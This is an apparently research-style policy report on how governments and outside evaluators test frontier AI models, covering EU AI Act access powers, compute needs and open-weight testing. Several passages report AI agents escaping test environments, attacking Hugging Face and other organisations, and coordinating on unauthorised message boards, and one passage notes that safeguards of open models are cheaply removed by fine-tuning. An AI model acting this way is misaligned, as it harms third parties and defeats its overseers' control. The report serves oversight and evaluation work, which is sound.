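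In an October article for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu proposes two changes to the order. She objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. She wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already work for the agencies involved and don't depend on developers for money. Government officials would still make the final decision.

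Liu accepts that outside assessment would take more time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. That is probably true if they only review the government's methods. If they repeat the tests, they will need their own access to the model and a second supply of tokens. A run of the week-long tasks costs $426,000, so this would soon become expensive. The centres also rely on government contracts, so they might hesitate to criticise the NSA.

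Second, she proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. An electricity company that wanted early access to a model, perhaps to search its systems for weaknesses, could then see whether it qualified. The government's test results would remain classified, so the company might receive the model without learning how well the model performed in the NSA's hacking tests.

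## The European Union: a legal power to test models

British and American testers have access to closed models because developers agree to provide it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access and fine developers that refuse. It does not appear to have used this power yet and is still assembling the people and equipment to do so.

In May the Commission still depended on companies to offer access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it. A Commission spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos.

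### What the Commission can demand

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose to public health, security or society. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model in the earlier example, at 6 × 10²⁴, would be below that threshold. A risk investigation would typically follow a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before an evaluation on either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

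Article 92 mentions access through an API and access to source code, but not weights. In July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. Article 92 does allow "further appropriate technical means", which is broad, though a developer might still argue that the regulation goes beyond the Act.

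The regulation also lets the Commission set a minimum speed for the model's responses and a minimum throughput, the amount of text the model must process per second. The developer may not impose limits that seriously hamper the test, so it couldn't comply by offering an API that answers ten prompts an hour. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the test, which would help keep the questions secret. British and American testers have to negotiate that secrecy by contract.

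The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, pick from a standing list after an open call, or buy services through EU procurement. When judging experts' independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out, but the rule is awkward because many people with experience testing frontier models gained it by working with developers.

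Under *Article 101*, also in the Commission's edition, a developer that fails to give access, deliberately or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

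### A hypothetical request

Suppose an American company sells a closed model in the EU, and the scientific panel warns that the model may be able to take over the control systems of a power grid. The AI Office could start with what the Act calls a structured dialogue, asking the company how it tested the model and what safeguards it uses. *Article 91* in the Commission's edition also lets the AI Office skip this step and send a formal request for documents and information. The request includes a deadline and a warning that incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines.

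The company replies that the model failed nearly all its hacking tests. However, it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, and the AI Office suspects that the cap held the score down. After the AI Office consults the AI Board, the Commission adopts a decision demanding access. It asks for a version of the model with its safeguards removed, no logging, and enough capacity for 355 attempts of up to a billion tokens each within 20 days. This requires a throughput of

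355 × 10⁹ / (20 × 86,400) ≈ 205,000 tokens per second.

If the decision set no minimum and the company supplied a tenth of that speed, the test would take 200 days.

At the high estimate used earlier, the tokens would cost $426,000. The regulation doesn't specify who pays. The company's duty to provide access without serious obstacles suggests that it would pay. But access must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the company could object to a very large demand. It would have little reason to refuse over the cost alone, since a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, more than a thousand times the cost of the test.

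Suppose the model then completes the attack in 40 of the 355 attempts. The Commission could order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before fining the company for breaking the Act, it would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. In an urgent case, if it had initial evidence of an infringement, it could order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping the model off the market.

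In this example the company pays for most of the computing, but the test runs on its machines, so the Commission still has to trust the company about the logging and which version of the model is being tested. Experts with access to the servers could check some of this, given enough time and skill. Switching off logging also makes an accident like AISI's July incident harder to catch, because the developer can't see the test and so can't stop an agent that escapes from it. The Commission would therefore need its own monitoring and staff on call.

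### What the AI Office would run a test with

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and testing is only one part of its work. It therefore turned to contractors. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) describes a tender worth €9 million for help with assessing systemic risks, roughly what CAISI receives from Congress in a single year. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, five of its six lots each cover one kind of risk:

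- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation
- wider harm to society and democracy

According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the contractors' tasks include running workshops on how each risk might arise and building test tools that stay private to the Commission. Private tests are a good use of the money because the Commission can reuse them on different developers' models. But the sum is small if it also has to cover inference. Divided equally, it would give each lot €1.5 million, enough for about four runs of the week-long tasks and nothing else.

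The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing a report by the German technology site Heise, says the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this in September but gave no details. Such an environment could host the simulated power grid in the example above while the model ran on the developer's servers.

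A larger project, due in 2027, is a European "evaluation capacity". In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission acknowledges that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and promises a call to establish this new body. It would support the AI Office and also test models for developers that need an outside evaluator. These roles could conflict. If a developer hired the body to test a model, the Commission would have to consider that contract before appointing it to investigate the developer.

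The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are planning a separate testing platform for the end of 2026, but it won't fill the gap. It is meant for organisations that want to use AI to defend their networks, and the action plan rules out using it to check compliance with the AI Act. Users will also have to arrange their own access to models and pay their own costs.

Chips may be easier to find. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU and participating countries, funds supercomputers across Europe, and "AI factories" attached to them give start-ups and researchers computing time and technical help. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, more than four times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. One per cent of JUPITER would give the AI Office 240 chips, or about 2.1 million GPU-hours a year, enough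 to study open-weight models and train small ones. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation entitles the AI Office to this time, so the office would have to obtain it under EuroHPC's rules. A developer might also reasonably object to putting a closed model's weights on a machine that hundreds of research teams use.

### What developers owe outside evaluators

Most outside testing under the Act will probably take place through the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code's safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and to give the AI Office any resulting reports, so the office can learn from tests it does not run.

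The chapter, as published in July 2025, also requires developers to give evaluation teams adequate compute, including enough for long attempts, parallel runs and repeats. It suggests the 20 business days mentioned earlier as adequate time. But it sets no minimum number of tokens, and a developer might consider 10 million per attempt adequate for hacking tests on which AISI found models still improving at 50 million. The Commission plans to propose criteria for outside evaluators, and could use them to require every report to include the token budget and whether success was still rising when the test stopped.

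In its first formal requests under the Act, the AI Office asks developers what access they give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

### What has happened since August

The Commission sent those requests in late August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. More than 30 companies received the copyright requests, so the number asked about safety may be much smaller. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that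 in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that all the companies had answered the safety questions. But on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that in July both companies had briefed the Commission on incidents before making them public. But by November Virkkunen was complaining that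 the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said investigations were possible.

The incidents also exposed a dispute over when the Act applies. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The companies may challenge that reading in court.

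The answer also matters for ordinary testing. If the Commission can't apply the Act to a model still in testing, it probably can't use Article 92 to demand access to the model before release, when a bad result would be most useful. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market in an emergency suggests that it has some authority before release. But to use that power, it would need initial evidence that the developer had broken the Act, which it might struggle to get without a test.

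Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty. A month later, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. According to Uuk's (2026) summary of their open letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they also want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results, since the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

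### Legal compulsion or technical means

Britain's experience in 2026 suggests that a legal right matters more than hardware. AISI's promised share of a supercomputer didn't help when the institute lost early access to the newest Mythos model. The threat of a large fine gives a developer a strong reason to cooperate, and an argument to use with its own government. But if the US government barred a company from sharing a model with the EU, the company might withdraw the model from Europe. The Commission seems to take this possibility seriously, since its action plan calls for contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign authority cuts off access to models with advanced hacking abilities.

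The opposing view is that a right to test is of little use to an office that can't run the test. Its staff must know which version of the model to ask for, how many tokens to allow and whether a failure comes from the model or the test. If the AI Office lacks such staff, a developer can satisfy it with documents. As far as is known, the Commission has demanded only documents so far.

The second view is right about the staff but less convincing about the chips. The Commission can test a closed model without a supercomputer because it can require the developer to supply the throughput, though it would still need its own machines to study how models are built. To run tests, it needs a small team that can design them, contain them and interpret the results. AISI's current cyber tests cost about $3,550 in tokens per model, so the Commission could afford a first evaluation before the European testing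 body opens in 2027, even if it had to pay for the tokens.

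## Open-weight models run on public machines

A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent or a legal power, as long as it has somewhere to run the model. Public supercomputers are large enough to run even the largest open models. But the most capable models are closed, so much of the value of this testing depends on how far findings about open models apply to closed ones.

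### The Kimi K3 assessment

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, published their joint results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They tested only hacking. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

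On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack described earlier, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, each with 100 million tokens, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The network has no defenders, so attacking it is much easier than breaking into a well-run company. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

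The institutes published four days before Kimi K3's weights were due to be released, so they probably tested the model on someone else's servers, unless Moonshot gave them an early copy. They don't say who hosted it, but they report that the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" led them to run only some of their tests, which made their estimate of its overall hacking ability less certain. Their best-known test of an open-weight model may therefore have had much the same limits as a test of a closed one.

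TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence. From then on, the institutes could have run the missing tests without asking anyone, kept their questions secret and used as many tokens as they could afford. AISI had said that it would test Kimi K3 again once the weights were published, but its list of blog posts showed no new result by 26 October. AISI's security incident, which began on 25 July, may have delayed the work.

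### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. To test it, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI tested DeepSeek's models the same way. It sent no prompts to either company's service, so neither company could read the questions or swap the model for another version.

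A tester who runs the model can also make mistakes that the developer wouldn't, and a wrong setting can make a strong model look weak. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two tests. It also chose a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to offer that version to its own users.

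Keeping the questions secret seems to have affected the scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repair problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, 14 points behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, 38 points behind. PortBench may be harder, but models may also have seen the public problems in training.

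CAISI capped PortBench attempts at a million "weighted" tokens, which can't be compared directly with AISI's caps. The weighted total is all the text the model writes, plus 23% of the new text it reads, plus 2% of all the text it reads, including repeats. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 new ones uses 315,000 of its million. The remaining 685,000 allow it to read about 34 million tokens in total, which is roughly what the cap in this example would be by AISI's method of counting.

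A tester that holds a model's weights can still face interference from its own government. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted the commerce secretary as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, after officials reportedly told it to pause, so the pause evidently had exceptions. But in an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI was no longer publishing some of its results on Chinese models.

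### How many chips a large model needs

A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The weights fill about one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Each of Isambard-AI's chips has 96 GB of fast memory, so the weights alone need

1,000 / 96 ≈ 10.4,

or at least 11 chips. The model also needs working memory, mainly to store what it has computed from the text it has already read. Sixteen chips leave about 536 GB for this. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, so one copy of the model takes 0.3% of the machine.

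Some open models are larger. Moonshot AI's successor to Kimi K3, available for download on the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, has 2.8 trillion weights. Nvidia lists Kimi K3 in a format that takes about half a byte per weight and tested it on eight of its newer chips. The table allows about the same proportion of working memory for each model and rounds up to whole computers, which have four chips each in Isambard-AI.

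| Model | Size of weights | Chips for weights alone | Chips with working memory | Share of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 11 | 16 | 0.3% |
| 2.8 trillion weights, half a byte each | 1.4 TB | 15 | 24 | 0.4% |
| 2.8 trillion weights, one byte each | 2.8 TB | 30 | 44 | 0.8% |

Even the largest model in the table needs less than 1% of Isambard-AI. A university with a few dozen suitable chips could also host a model that size, though it would have little computing capacity left for anything else.

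The speed of a single attempt depends mainly on how fast the chips can read their memory. A model that uses all its weights has to read the whole terabyte to write each token. Each chip reads about 4 terabytes a second, so 16 chips can produce at most about 64 tokens a second for one attempt. Many large models use only a small fraction of their weights for each token, so they can run much faster, up to the point where the chips spend most of their time waiting for one another.

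Several attempts can share each reading of the weights, so total output can be far higher than the speed of one attempt suggests. Working memory limits how many attempts can run at once. If each needs 10 GB to store its history, 536 GB is enough for about 50.

Suppose that one copy of the trillion-weight model processes 10,000 tokens a second across all attempts, including text that it rereads. AISI's cyber suite, with 355 attempts of 50 million tokens each, would take

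355 × 50,000,000 / 10,000 ≈ 1.8 million seconds,

or about 20 days. That is about 7,900 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $16,000 at the assumed rent of $2 an hour. Ten copies on 160 chips would finish in two days. If each attempt took a billion tokens, the test would need 20 copies on 320 chips, about 6% of Isambard-AI, to finish in 20 days. It would use about 158,000 GPU-hours, well within what a single project could win in the UK's 2026 science call.

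The speed is a guess, and a poor set-up could be several times slower. But a public machine can clearly host such a model, and a government that wants to run a large test quickly needs a few hundred chips, not thousands, for a few weeks. It also has to contain the agents. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment in August.

### What a tester can do with the weights

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. A tester who has the weights can look for such behaviour by recording the model's activations. The tester might compare the activations when the model answers honestly with those when it follows an instruction to lie, then search for the second pattern during normal use. The tester can also change the activations and see whether the answer changes, which helps show whether the pattern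 causes the behaviour or only accompanies it.

American researchers can study open-weight models on public machines through the National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University in Boston. NSF gave the project $9 million in 2024, and it uses computers at NCSA in Illinois. A researcher writes a short program with the project's free software, NNsight, to specify which activations to read or change. The service runs the program on a model that is already loaded and returns the values requested.

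Sharing a loaded model saves a lot of hardware. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and, at two bytes each, needs at least nine chips with 96 GB of memory each. A research group might need those chips for only a few seconds at a time, so many groups can use the same copy. A government shouldn't send secret questions to a university's service, but it can run the same software on its own machine.

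Testers can also use the weights to find out how easily someone could undo a model's safeguards. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that a team led by Steph Guerra tried undoing the safeguards of several open-weight models and found it "pretty trivial and low-cost". CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2 but didn't try this, so its results on refusals show only how the unaltered model responds to prompts.

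Some developers hope to solve this problem by removing dangerous material before training, because an attacker can't extract knowledge that a model never learned. AISI's October study tested this idea on protein models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Scientists use these models to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. In the study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the training data.

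The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, but stayed about as good on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. But fine-tuning the models on the missing viral families restored the lost ability. Even for the largest models, this cost only about $80 (40 GPU-hours at $2 each).

An earlier study of ordinary language models seemed more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the University of Oxford, AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI filtered out text on dangerous biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. But those models had only 6.9 billion weights, so by the rule of thumb for training, that much fine-tuning takes

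6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or about nine GPU-hours at the chip speed assumed earlier. An attacker could easily afford ten times as much. The filter's real strength may be that the right training text is hard to find, and the protein study suggests that it offers little protection once an attacker has the data.

Developers have begun to use the filtering of training data to justify open releases. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said the model scored 81.0% on its internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, but nobody had independently verified this. A government could download the model, fine-tune it on hacking data and measure how quickly the ability returned. It couldn't repeat Moonshot's comparison without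 the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has not said it will publish.

Fine-tuning a model this large takes more hardware than running it. Adjusting every weight typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 45 TB for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would take at least 467 of Isambard-AI's chips, almost 9% of the machine. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. An attacker would probably use these methods, so a tester should start with them.

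Having the weights also lets researchers investigate why test results differ. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment about two weeks later. The small difference may come from the test software, and anyone with the same weights and the details of both set-ups can check.

### Apertus and the study of training

Researchers can examine a trained model through its published weights, but they can learn little from them about how it was trained. Moonshot, for example, says it removed hacking data, but an outsider can't confirm that from the weights. To study how training shapes a model, researchers also need the training data, the code and ideally copies of the model saved during training.

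Switzerland's Apertus provides all of these. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained the larger model on about 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips of the public supercomputer Alps. The chips are the same type as Isambard-AI's. By the rule of thumb, the training took

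6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

almost the same as the example model at the start and below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At the assumed chip speed, that is about 4.4 million GPU-hours, or a month and a half on 4,096 chips without interruptions.

A researcher can use Apertus to study when during training a model learned to do something, and which documents it had been trained on by then. If the researcher suspects that a model picked up a false belief from a group of websites, they can search the training data for those sites and test copies of the model saved before and after it was trained on them. To prove that the websites caused the belief, the researcher would have to train the model again without them. This is practical for a small model, but retraining the 70-billion-parameter version would take three-quarters of Isambard-AI's chips for weeks.

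Apertus shows that a small country can train a serious model on a public machine and let outsiders inspect the whole process, but it is far less capable than the models that worry governments most. It hasn't learned to carry out a 20-hour network attack, for example, so researchers can't use it to study how a model learns to do so.

### Whether open models are enough for public research

Open models would be almost sufficient if they were only slightly behind closed ones. Epoch AI puts the lag at about four months across a broad range of tests. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on longer simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI is less confident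 in the second figure because it has fewer of those simulations. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't optimise its set-up for them.

CAISI's estimates of how far open models trail closed ones also vary. It puts GLM-5.2's overall ability level with that of a closed model released about six months earlier. It puts DeepSeek V4, another leading open model, eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

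A lag of a few months can matter a lot when models improve quickly. At AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle hacking tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time is 2.9 months, as the tests with larger budgets suggested, closed models can handle tasks about 2.6 to 5.3 times as long. Open-weight models may also lack some abilities entirely. Kimi K3, for example, failed to achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws.

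The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may explain that gap. The House committee claims that much of China's apparent progress relies on abilities extracted from American models this way. If so, an open model might imitate a closed one well on familiar problems but fall short on hard ones, which would make it a misleading substitute in the tests that matter most for security.

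Methods are the most likely to carry over from open models to closed ones, though a lie detector built on an open model's activations would need retraining, because two models store the same idea in different patterns of numbers. Test designs, monitoring software and ways of choosing a token budget carry over more easily, since they don't depend on a model's internals.

General findings about training may carry over, but only if they hold across sizes and types of model. For example, the protein study's largest model is about 900 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro and reads amino acids instead of English, so the $80 figure doesn't indicate what it would cost to restore a large language model's hacking skills. The study still shows that a developer who relies on filtering should test it against fine-tuning.

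Studying an open model reveals very little about what a particular closed model can do or tends to do. Five of the seven models in AISI's July incident did nothing unsanctioned, and a government that had studied only those five would have had no warning about Mythos 5. Tests on open models also can't show how well a closed service's safeguards work, because the service may block requests with separate filters, monitor its users and ban accounts.

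Some government research on open models is useful even if its findings don't apply to closed ones. Criminals can run open models without supervision, so what these models can do is itself a security problem. Open models can also be more useful in an emergency. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models misclassified its work as hacking and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

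But governments can't count on a steady supply of new open models. Many of the strongest come from China, which recently proposed export controls on AI that creates malware and restrictions on AI that helps find security flaws, according to The Indian Express. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. A public laboratory can keep the models it has already downloaded, but within a year, studying them may reveal little about what the newest closed models can do.

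## Access to closed models, and whether compute can replace it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate how the agents behaved. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI risk. The researchers describe the terms of their access in unusual detail, so their work is a good case for judging how much extra compute would help outsiders examine a closed model.

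### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

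Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data. They couldn't prompt the main model, an internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems but could request data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth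 with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version. The researchers were allowed to say whether the redactions mattered, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

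METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts. There were too many for three people to read. If the average transcript had five million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read them all.

OpenAI did relax the limit on compute, raising the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. At $1.20 per million tokens, the maximum price implied by AISI's cyber tests, $400,000 buys about 333 billion tokens. Processing them would take almost six days of continuous running at the original limit and 14 hours at the final one.

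More compute might have helped in a few other places. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the exact time of every action within its time and compute constraints, so the researchers estimated most of the times. They also couldn't repeat some early experiments on the fuller data from the third visit. But more compute would not have reactivated the main model, added an eighth question or prevented a redaction.

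More compute would not have made the AI analysts reliable either. They produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers didn't notice some of the errors for some time. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the team couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Running more copies of the same model would have produced more pages to check. A government with its own chips could have used a different model for a second opinion, but only if OpenAI had let the transcripts leave its premises.

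METR had earlier proposed a much broader investigation, which would try to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Investigators would probably need both access to copies of the model saved during training and the compute to run a lot of inference on them to find out when the behaviour appeared.

### Access, information and time

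Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things outside testers need: access to the model, information about it, and time. Useful information includes the training data, the safeguards and the results of the developer's own tests. A tester who knows which attacks the developer has already tried can use tokens to try others. The authors combine model access and information into three levels, AL1 to AL3. The table adds an example test for each level.

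| Level | What the tester gets | A test it permits | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Give a version without refusals a hacking task | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | Fine-tune the model to see whether it reveals dangerous knowledge | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Alter activations to see whether the model is hiding an ability | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

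They think the levels match the standards in the EU's code of practice, which accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods as appropriate. Despite its name, "best practice" is the lowest of these. On their reading, a developer could meet the code's standard for some models by offering little more than the ability to send prompts and read the answers.

Better access can save compute. Suppose a model chooses the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A black-box tester has to ask repeatedly, and after 100 attempts the standard error is still

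√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or almost five percentage points. If the model answers without reasoning first, a grey-box tester can read the probability of each option from a single reply. The saving is greater for rare answers. A black-box tester would need tens of thousands of attempts to see a one-in-10,000 answer a few times. But log-probabilities (the internal signal that gives these figures) help much less with a network attack, where success depends on thousands of steps.

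Developers have a reason to withhold even log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit neatly into these levels. The team couldn't query the main model, so they had less than AL1 access to it, yet they saw its raw reasoning, which Hurel and colleagues place at AL2. For an investigation into what a model has already done, good records may be more useful than access to the model. A contract should list what the tester will receive, because the name of a level isn't specific enough.

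### An experiment in trading one resource for another

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how far an auditor can make up for poor access with more data or compute. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. Each probe received whatever an auditor could see of a model and judged, for example, whether an answer was a lie. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could score each probe.

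The researchers varied access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's output alone to its internal layers, starting with those nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries and compute by the number of weights in the probe. They trained probes for every combination, with 64 runs of each to allow for chance, and then looked for different combinations that worked equally well. Where they found them, an auditor could swap some of one resource for another.

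| Task | Models audited | Data | Weights in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

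A fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model gives one group an average score of 0.60 and another 0.45, the gap is 0.15. More queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. With 100 queries and a large probe, an auditor could estimate the gap well without seeing inside the model.

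In the manipulation task, a simulated developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. The researchers chose substitutes that reversed the answer but were still plausible. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

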